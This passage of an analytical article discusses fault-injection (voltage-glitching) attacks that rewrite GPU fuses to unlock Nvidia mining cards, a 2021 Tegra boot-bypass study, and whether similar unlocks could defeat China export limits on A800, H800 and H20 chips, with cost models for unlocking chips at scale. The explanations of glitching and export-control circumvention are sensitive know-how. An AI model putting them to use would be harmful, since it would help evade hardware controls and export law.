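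Power could be another constraint. Nvidia designed the mining card to run 70 SMs on 250 watts. With 124 SMs doing heavy tensor calculations, the chip may have to lower its clock rate to stay within that limit, which would reduce or cancel the gain from the extra SMs.

The extra SMs should make little difference to how fast a language model writes for a single user, because that depends on memory speed, which is nearly equal on the two cards. With a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, the modified card could produce at most about 54 tokens per second and the A100 about 55. The extra SMs should help more with long prompts or many simultaneous users.

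On 4 December, Popular AI wrote that tensor-core speed and language-model speed still needed their own tests. Until someone compares the two cards on such work, it is reasonable to expect a program that uses one card to run about as fast on the modified card as on an A100. Tests have shown the modified card to be faster only for arithmetic outside the tensor cores.

### Other owners' attempts

Antipov and Ernicke both report Kate's estimate that finding a disturbance that works takes one to 48 hours of repeated restarts. The time varies because individual dies respond differently.

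Other owners soon repeated the result. A developer adapted the method to a cheap, widely available hobbyist circuit board, and on 15 November someone posting as NolmerPortion reported 80 gigabytes and 126 SMs. Popular AI says this took nearly 15 hours, with help from AI coding tools. Both the time and the SM count are within the ranges Kate gave. Later in November, more owners reported reaching 80 gigabytes, while others reported failures while programming the fuses.

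Nobody has published a count of the attempts, so the failure rate is unknown. Forum reports may understate it, as in the Radeon HD 6950 survey.

If the voltage drop has no useful effect, the owner can usually restart the card and try again, but a wrongly written fuse is permanent. Ernicke and Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, both warn that a mistake can leave the card unusable. The owner of a faulty Radeon 9500 could go back to four pipelines, but the owner of this card has to identify the faulty SMs and keep them off in the permanent settings.

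The circuit board for the attack cost Kate only $8 to $10, Leong reports, but the cards had become much more expensive. Used cards had sold for about $100 to $200 earlier in 2026, before the software unlock. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* gives a price of $2,500 for the mining card, compared with $20,000 for an A100. 华商网 gives about $3,000 for the 8-gigabyte version.

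At $3,000, a card with 80 usable gigabytes costs about $38 per gigabyte, compared with $250 for the A100. With the free software unlock, the same card has 64 gigabytes at $47 per gigabyte and needs no soldering or permanent changes. The new fuses add 25% more memory and about 77% more SMs. If one attempt in ten ruined a card (an invented figure), the average loss would be $300 per attempt. That might be acceptable to someone who needs the SMs or NVLink, but it is a lot to pay for only 16 more gigabytes.

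### The attack on a car processor in 2021

Researchers had already used fault injection to get past fuse settings on another Nvidia chip. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* examined the Tegra X2, which Tesla used in its driver-assistance system and Mercedes-Benz in its dashboard computers. The chip contains a hidden start-up program that Nvidia uses for testing and disables with fuses in the chips it sells. The program accepts code without checking for a signature, so only the fuse setting kept outsiders from using it.

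The researchers disturbed the processor's supply voltage as it checked the fuses, and the chip started the hidden program anyway. They could then run their own code with the highest privileges and extract the keys that decrypt the software for later stages of start-up. The first successes came after about eight hours of automatic attempts. Once they knew what to look for, they could repeat the attack within ten seconds, and usually within two.

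The attack on the car's computer made the chip behave briefly as if its fuses had different values, without changing them. An attacker would therefore have to disturb the chip again at every start, perhaps with a small device hidden inside the computer. Kate used a similar disturbance to write new fuses, so the modified card no longer needs the attack.

Nvidia repeated the 2021 experiments and confirmed that the Tegra X2 and earlier Tegra chips were vulnerable. It said all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. That statement did not cover the GA100, which is not a Tegra chip and had been on the market since 2020.

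The paper describes two types of countermeasure. A chip can monitor its supply voltage and shut down when it detects a suspicious drop. Its software can also perform important checks twice and store critical settings as long patterns, so that a few wrong bits are unlikely to turn "locked" into "unlocked". Neither method catches every fault, so the researchers recommend using both. They found most of the software defences in leaked start-up code for an improved version of the older Tegra X1, but not in the Tegra X2.

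Kate told Nvidia's product security team about the vulnerability before she published. Another researcher had independently found it, and Kate thought that describing it openly was in the public interest. Antipov and 华商网 both mention the disclosure, but neither reports a reply from Nvidia.

A physical attack is harder to stop with new firmware than the error Pry found. In 2021, Nvidia suggested covering the sensitive contacts on vulnerable products with tough resin or a metal shield. Such a cover can slow down a thief tampering with someone else's car, but Nvidia can't add it to mining cards already owned by the people who want to modify them.

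## What the 2026 results mean for A800, H800, H20 and newer chips

Every fuse unlock published so far has been on the CMP 170HX mining card. The A800, the first chip Nvidia restricted for China, uses the same GA100 die, so part of the result may apply to it too. There is much less evidence for the H800 and H20, which belong to the later Hopper generation, and for the newest restricted versions, which belong to Blackwell.

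| Chip | Generation | Most an unlock could restore | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Ampere (GA100) | NVLink from 400 to 600 GB/s | NVLink restored on GA100 mining cards |
| H800 | Hopper | NVLink from 400 to 900 GB/s, plus FP64 speed | None on Hopper |
| H20 | Hopper | 16-bit speed from 148 to 989 TFLOPS | 16-bit tensor speed restored on GA100 |
| RTX 5090 D | Blackwell | 41% more AI speed | None on Blackwell |
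| B30A (planned) | Blackwell | Not the second die, which is absent | Not applicable |

AMD's MI308 isn't in the table because AMD designs its own start-up hardware, and nothing learned about Nvidia's fuses applies to it.

### A800: the same die, but nobody has shown an unlock

Kate reports that her method lets an owner blow any fuse on a GA100, and it restored NVLink between two of her mining cards. An A800 owner would have much less to restore than Kate did, since the chip differs from an A100 only in NVLink speed, probably because four of the 12 connections are missing.

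It is uncertain whether Kate's method would restore the A800's four disabled NVLink connections. She found that new fuses loosen restrictions on several of the chip's functions, but the A800's limit may not be one of them. Enabling NVLink on the mining card also required changing the board and bypassing a firmware check, which Nvidia had a legal reason to make stricter on the A800. Some A800s may also have faults in those four connections, because a die needed only eight working ones to be sold as an A800.

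The version of the card matters too. The bridge that joins two A800s in ordinary PCIe slots should already support the full speed. But Lenovo Press lists an A800 board that holds four GPUs, where the connections run through the board. If Nvidia left out the wiring for the unused connections, the owner would need a different board to get the full speed.

Unlocking the A800's NVLink would speed up most work only slightly. Suppose a training step on an A100 takes 0.9 seconds of arithmetic and 0.1 seconds of NVLink traffic. The A800 takes 1.05 seconds, so a perfect unlock makes the step 5% faster. Turning on extra SMs as well would help more. With 120 SMs instead of 108, the arithmetic takes 0.81 seconds and the whole step 0.91, which is 15% faster than on the original A800. But an A100 owner could turn on the same SMs, so most of this gain doesn't come from removing the export limit.

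Some GA100 cards with more SMs than an A100 were already on sale in China. Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market* describes cards with 124 SMs and 96 gigabytes of memory and gives two possible explanations, Nvidia prototypes or secret modifications. Prototypes are more likely because 96 gigabytes requires six working 16-gigabyte stacks, one more than an 80-gigabyte A100 uses, and a workshop could not have added the sixth.

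### How Hopper starts up

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with Hopper. The design has to withstand a cloud company that installs different firmware or a modified driver, much as an owner who wants to unlock a card might. Nvidia has published few details. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), pieced the design together from patents, talks, Nvidia's open driver code and experiments on H100s. Much simplified, an H100 starts like this:

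1. The Foundation Security Processor, a small processor inside the GPU, has to start first. Its boot ROM checks the signature on its firmware. On boards that have a separate security chip, that chip checks the firmware as well.
2. The driver sends it the first part of the firmware for a second processor, which manages the GPU. The security processor checks this part before it runs.
3. That first part then loads the rest of the firmware and checks it.
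4. A third processor sets up the confidential mode.

The GA100 also checks signatures. Hopper adds the outside chip and the new security processor, and it can produce an attestation report, a signed description of the GPU's firmware and settings. Each GPU signs with its own key, which Nvidia stores in fuses at the factory. Each report contains 64 measurements, which the customer's software compares with reference values from Nvidia.

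These changes should help against an attack like Jon Pry's, which exploited an error in signed firmware. Hopper's firmware is different enough that the same exploit is unlikely to work on it unchanged, although its new code may contain other errors.

Signature checks may not help much against Kate's method, because they protect the firmware and not the circuit that controls the fuses. On Hopper, it also matters whether the chip detects a sudden voltage drop and whether additional fuses can loosen a restriction, as they do on the GA100. Nvidia has not published either detail. Both studies by Gu and colleagues exclude sophisticated physical attacks and examine how well the GPU protects data, not how well it enforces product limits.

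An owner trying to unlock their own chip can also leave confidential mode off, though the mode does hide a lot from a curious server operator. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host computer with the mode on and off. With it on, only 0.02% of the locations returned a nonzero value. With it off, 8% did, and another 80% returned errors.

Nvidia knew about the danger of voltage attacks by 2021, when it confirmed the attack on its car processor. Hopper's design was probably almost finished by then, since it came out in 2022. Blackwell came later, which gave Nvidia more time to add protection. Blackwell may also start differently, because Gu and colleagues infer from the driver that the processor that sets up the confidential mode can now start the GPU's main firmware too. An unlock for Hopper might have to be developed again for Blackwell.

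### Nobody has published a comparable break on Hopper or Blackwell

Gu and colleagues found that a malicious server operator could see which commands a customer's software was sending to an H100, though not their contents, and could perhaps repeat or reorder some of them. These weaknesses would not let an owner run unsigned firmware or turn on a disabled SM.

*FATCAT*, a November 2026 paper on fault injection, reported vulnerabilities to Nvidia's security team on 9 October and received an acknowledgement ten days later. Its stated target is "chip-level alignment", which is a different goal from lifting the limits that separate one product from another.

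Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory* explains that on certain Hopper GPUs, the company's diagnostic software can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses. It does this on cards that customers already own, so they don't have to return them. Fuses on at least some Hopper cards can therefore be programmed after the sale, given the right authorisation.

This repair only removes a capability, which is the safe direction by Kate's standard. We can't tell from it whether other Hopper fuses can restore one. According to the advisory, the repair alters the GPU's measurements, so a fuse change can be visible from outside, and attestation could fail with some older drivers until Nvidia accounted for the change.

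### H20: the largest gain

The H20 has the most performance to recover, and most of the gain would come from restoring full tensor speed in the SMs that are already enabled. Nvidia never disclosed the chip's SM count. The figure of 78 comes from a benchmark entry, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

The mining card offers some indirect evidence on whether an H20 owner could recover tensor speed. The software unlock restored the card's 16-bit tensor speed but not its 8-bit speed. At least one of Nvidia's tensor limits was therefore reversible, and Nvidia can apparently limit each number format separately. An H20 owner might recover speed in one format but not another.

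Faster NVLink is the main thing a buyer would gain by unlocking an H800. Nvidia confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent use the chip but declined to disclose exactly how it differs from the H100, according to Data Center Dynamics. The location of the limit is therefore as unclear as it is on the A800, and nobody has demonstrated a way to change the H800's fuses.

### Why unlocks could matter

The main reason to take this seriously is that most of the missing performance is already physically in China. Export officers can stop a shipment of H100s, but they can't remove working tensor cores from H20s that Chinese companies have installed. If someone found a way to enable them, a company with 10,000 H20s could gain as much 16-bit speed as about 4,400 H100s provide, without importing more chips.

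Methods also spread quickly after the first success. Finding the weakness takes rare skill, but other people can repeat the result with much less. A free program followed Pry's paper within about two months, and another owner repeated Kate's result within five days. According to Popular AI, the free program's developer stopped working on it in late November, but others continued with their own versions.

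The 2026 results involved a mining card that had recently cost about $150, so hobbyists could ruin one and buy another. Few of them own an H20, and nobody can plug the common server version into a home computer, so far fewer people will look for a weakness in it. That makes a public method less likely. This reasoning applies less to a large company or a government laboratory, which can afford to ruin a hundred chips and has no reason to publish what it finds.

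Another reply is that Chinese buyers have alternatives to unlocking chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, regulators in Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively banned purchases. Companies then turned to second-hand A100s and H100s, which workshops rebuild into systems for running AI models. Some companies can also get licensed H200s. Buyers have less reason to unlock a restricted chip as long as they can get full versions at a tolerable price.

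### Why they might not

A data centre needs thousands of chips that all work the same way, but each chip has to be unlocked individually. At 24 hours of restarts per card, about the middle of the range that Antipov reports, 1,000 chips would take 24,000 hours. A machine can do the restarts, so 50 test stations running day and night would finish in 20 days. Technicians from China's repair shops could do the rest of the work.

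Variation between dies is a more serious problem. When companies train a large model, all GPUs usually have to finish a step before any can start the next, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole group. If some chips have 120 working SMs and others have 126, the additional six are mostly wasted. An operator could enable 120 SMs on every chip that has at least that many and use the weaker chips for other work, which is the same sorting Nvidia does at the factory. This problem does not arise with the H20's tensor limit because every H20 should have the same number of tested SMs.

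Server hardware could also limit unlocked chips. The H20's NVLink already runs at full speed, so its boards and switches need no faster connections, but 1,000 unlocked chips could need an additional 300 kilowatts of power and cooling. On an H800, the switch chips that link the GPUs in a server would have to accept the restored connections, and nobody outside Nvidia has said whether they would.

Nvidia could also write a driver that detects an unlocked chip and won't run it. An owner could stay on an older driver but would miss later improvements, and the free mining-card program already depends on particular versions of Linux and the driver. Losing Nvidia's support would matter more to an ordinary business than to a company like DeepSeek, whose engineers wrote their own low-level code for the H800.

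Nvidia can also change later production, and fixing a physical weakness in the chip probably requires a new version of it. This can't help with the A800 and H800, because Nvidia withdrew both in 2023 and won't make more. A fix would protect Blackwell products and their successors.

The objections therefore hold more strongly for hobbyists and ordinary companies than for a large buyer with many identical chips and its own engineers, which is the kind of buyer that export rules mainly concern.

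### What it would cost to unlock 1,000 chips

Whether such a buyer would bother depends on the price. The following comparison assumes that someone has found a method for the H20. Apart from the chips' speeds, the figures are assumptions chosen to be easy to replace:

- The company owns 1,000 H20s, and a new one costs $12,000.
- Each chip takes four hours of staff time at $50 an hour. The automatic restarts run unattended.
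- One chip in ten is ruined, and the company replaces it with an ordinary H20.
- Each success restores full tensor speed, which adds 437 TFLOPS (from 148 to 585), and needs $1,000 of extra power and cooling equipment.
- The full version, an H100 or similar, costs $30,000.

The 900 successful unlocks add about 393,000 TFLOPS, equivalent to 398 H100s, which would cost $11.9 million. Unlocking costs $2.3 million: $0.2 million for staff, $1.2 million for ruined chips and $0.9 million for power and cooling. The company saves $9.6 million, minus whatever it spent finding the method.

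| Changed assumption | Saving |
|---|---|
| None | $9.6 million |
| 40 hours of staff time per chip instead of four | $7.8 million |
| Full version costs $15,000 | $3.7 million |
| Full version smuggled in at $45,000 | $15.6 million |
| Half the chips ruined | About zero |
| The unlock restores the missing SMs but not tensor speed | $0.5 million |

Labour hardly matters, even at ten times the assumed hours. The failure rate matters a great deal, but nobody knows it, even for the mining card. The gain per chip is just as important because it determines how many failures the company can tolerate.

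This becomes clearer with the other chips. Suppose an A800 costs $20,000 and an H800 $30,000, and the training program spends a tenth of its time on NVLink traffic when it runs on the full version. If the company values extra speed at the price of the chips it would otherwise have to buy, unlocking stops paying at these failure rates:

| Chip | Gain from the unlock | Failure rate at which it stops paying |
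|---|---|---|
| A800, NVLink only | 5% | 4% |
| H800, NVLink only | 12.5% | 11% |
| H20, full tensor speed | 295% | 50% |

The chip with the best evidence for an unlock is also the one whose buyer would gain the least from it. If unlocking ruined one chip in ten, a company with 1,000 A800s would lose about $1.3 million.

The H20 calculation overstates the value of unlocking in one respect, because buying 398 H100s would also add about 32 terabytes of fast memory and unlocking adds none. The comparison is reasonable for training, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. But a company that uses its H20s to answer a few requests at a time is limited by memory speed, so it would pay the $2.3 million and gain almost nothing.

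Whether anyone would try to find a method depends on what the research costs and how many chips it would unlock. If the research costs $10 million, a company with 1,000 H20s would make a small loss. Spread over 100,000 chips, the same research costs $100 per chip. A single large owner could justify that, and so could a government that shared the method with several companies.

Smugglers also risk arrest. Gamers Nexus mentions two arrests in California over the alleged smuggling of tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs. A company that unlocks chips in its own data centre ships nothing across a border and needs no middlemen, so this is harder for US investigators to notice.

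### What this means for the export rules

The 2023 rule relies on the speed the manufacturer claims, so the H20's total processing performance (TPP) legally stays below the threshold whatever an owner later does to the chip. At full tensor speed, its actual TPP would be almost twice the level at which the rule controls every data-centre chip. The threshold is only as reliable as the speed limit built into the chip, and the rule includes no test of how hard that limit is to remove.

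The limit on performance density makes this worse because it gives chipmakers a reason to sell large dies with parts disabled, which leaves a lot of hardware that could be recovered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could instead count everything on the die, including disabled units. The H20 would then have needed a licence from the start, but so would many products with little to unlock. The RTX 4090 D has 114 of its die's 144 SMs turned on. Counting all 144 would raise its TPP from about 4,710 to about 5,950, although some of the 30 disabled SMs are probably broken.

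A narrower option would be to bring back the phrase "programmable to have" from the 2022 rule and specify which attacks a limit has to withstand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts attackers into three tiers. The weakest mostly alter firmware or exploit software errors, and good signature checks can stop them. Physical attacks become realistic in the higher tiers, but the paper predicts that they will remain "selective rather than industrial".

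Kate's result fits that description so far, since each card needs individual treatment. It also suggests that the tiers are closer together than they sound, since a hobbyist could repeat the work with cheap equipment. Even if the first successful physical attack requires a well-funded laboratory, a regulator who assumes that later ones will too may be wrong.

### Proposals for security built into the chip

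Some proposals would add controls beyond a fixed speed limit. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission. The GA100 results show the risk of relying on one circuit to protect everything, because a single weakness in the fuse controller opened up the memory, the SMs and NVLink together. They don't show that the proposed mechanisms would fail, since Kate changed product settings and did not attack a location check.

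Firmware is the cheapest way to introduce such a mechanism. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that modified firmware could make existing accelerators require periodic authorisation. Fault injection is a risk, and owners of chips already in China have no reason to install an update that can switch the chips off.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers a harder case, in which a state has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. It proposes spreading security circuits across the die, right next to circuits the chip needs to work, so that cutting one out risks destroying the chip. The security circuits would run checks at unpredictable times, and altering a single connection would not defeat them. This design would remove the GA100's central weak point. The proposal also notes that chips made with processes below 7 nanometres have features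 too small for the most common ion-beam machines to edit. More precise machines exist but are more expensive, so the small features protect a shipment of thousands of chips better than a single chip.

The need for repairs complicates all such schemes. *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* discusses a GPU that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. Reliably recognising an attack is harder than destroying the chip, and an owner who can never open a broken machine may have to throw it away. Nvidia's memory repair on Hopper involves a milder version of the same conflict. Customers benefit because fuses can still change after the sale, but an attacker can study every legitimate way to change them.

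Attestation may be more practical where the buyer has agreed to be checked, as under the H200 licences. A regulator could require regular reports from the chips and compare them with Nvidia's reference values. Nvidia's advisory suggests that at least some fuse changes would show up in these reports. However, a report can be trusted only as far as the chip that signs it, and a buyer without a licence doesn't have to send one.

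### Limits met by leaving the circuits out

An unlock cannot add circuits that the maker never built. A buyer of the planned B30A might be able to re-enable disabled units on its single die. Adding a second die would require a chip-packaging factory and a supply of dies, and a buyer with both would not need the B30A.

Makers prefer to disable parts with fuses because a new die is expensive and takes years to design, while fuses let them respond to a new rule within weeks, as Nvidia did with the H20. Modern packages also let makers leave parts out without designing a new die. Blackwell consists of two dies, so Nvidia can leave one out. A maker can also fit fewer memory stacks or omit the package wiring for some NVLink connections.

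The mining card shows why a regulator would have to ask for this explicitly. Nvidia could have built it with only the advertised memory, but shipped most 8-gigabyte cards with about 80 gigabytes, presumably because the packages were available. A rule could, for example, set a lower TPP threshold for chips with disabled units than for chips built without those units.

Leaving circuits out of a chip fixes that chip's maximum speed, but it doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can connect or ensure that the permitted speed is sensible.
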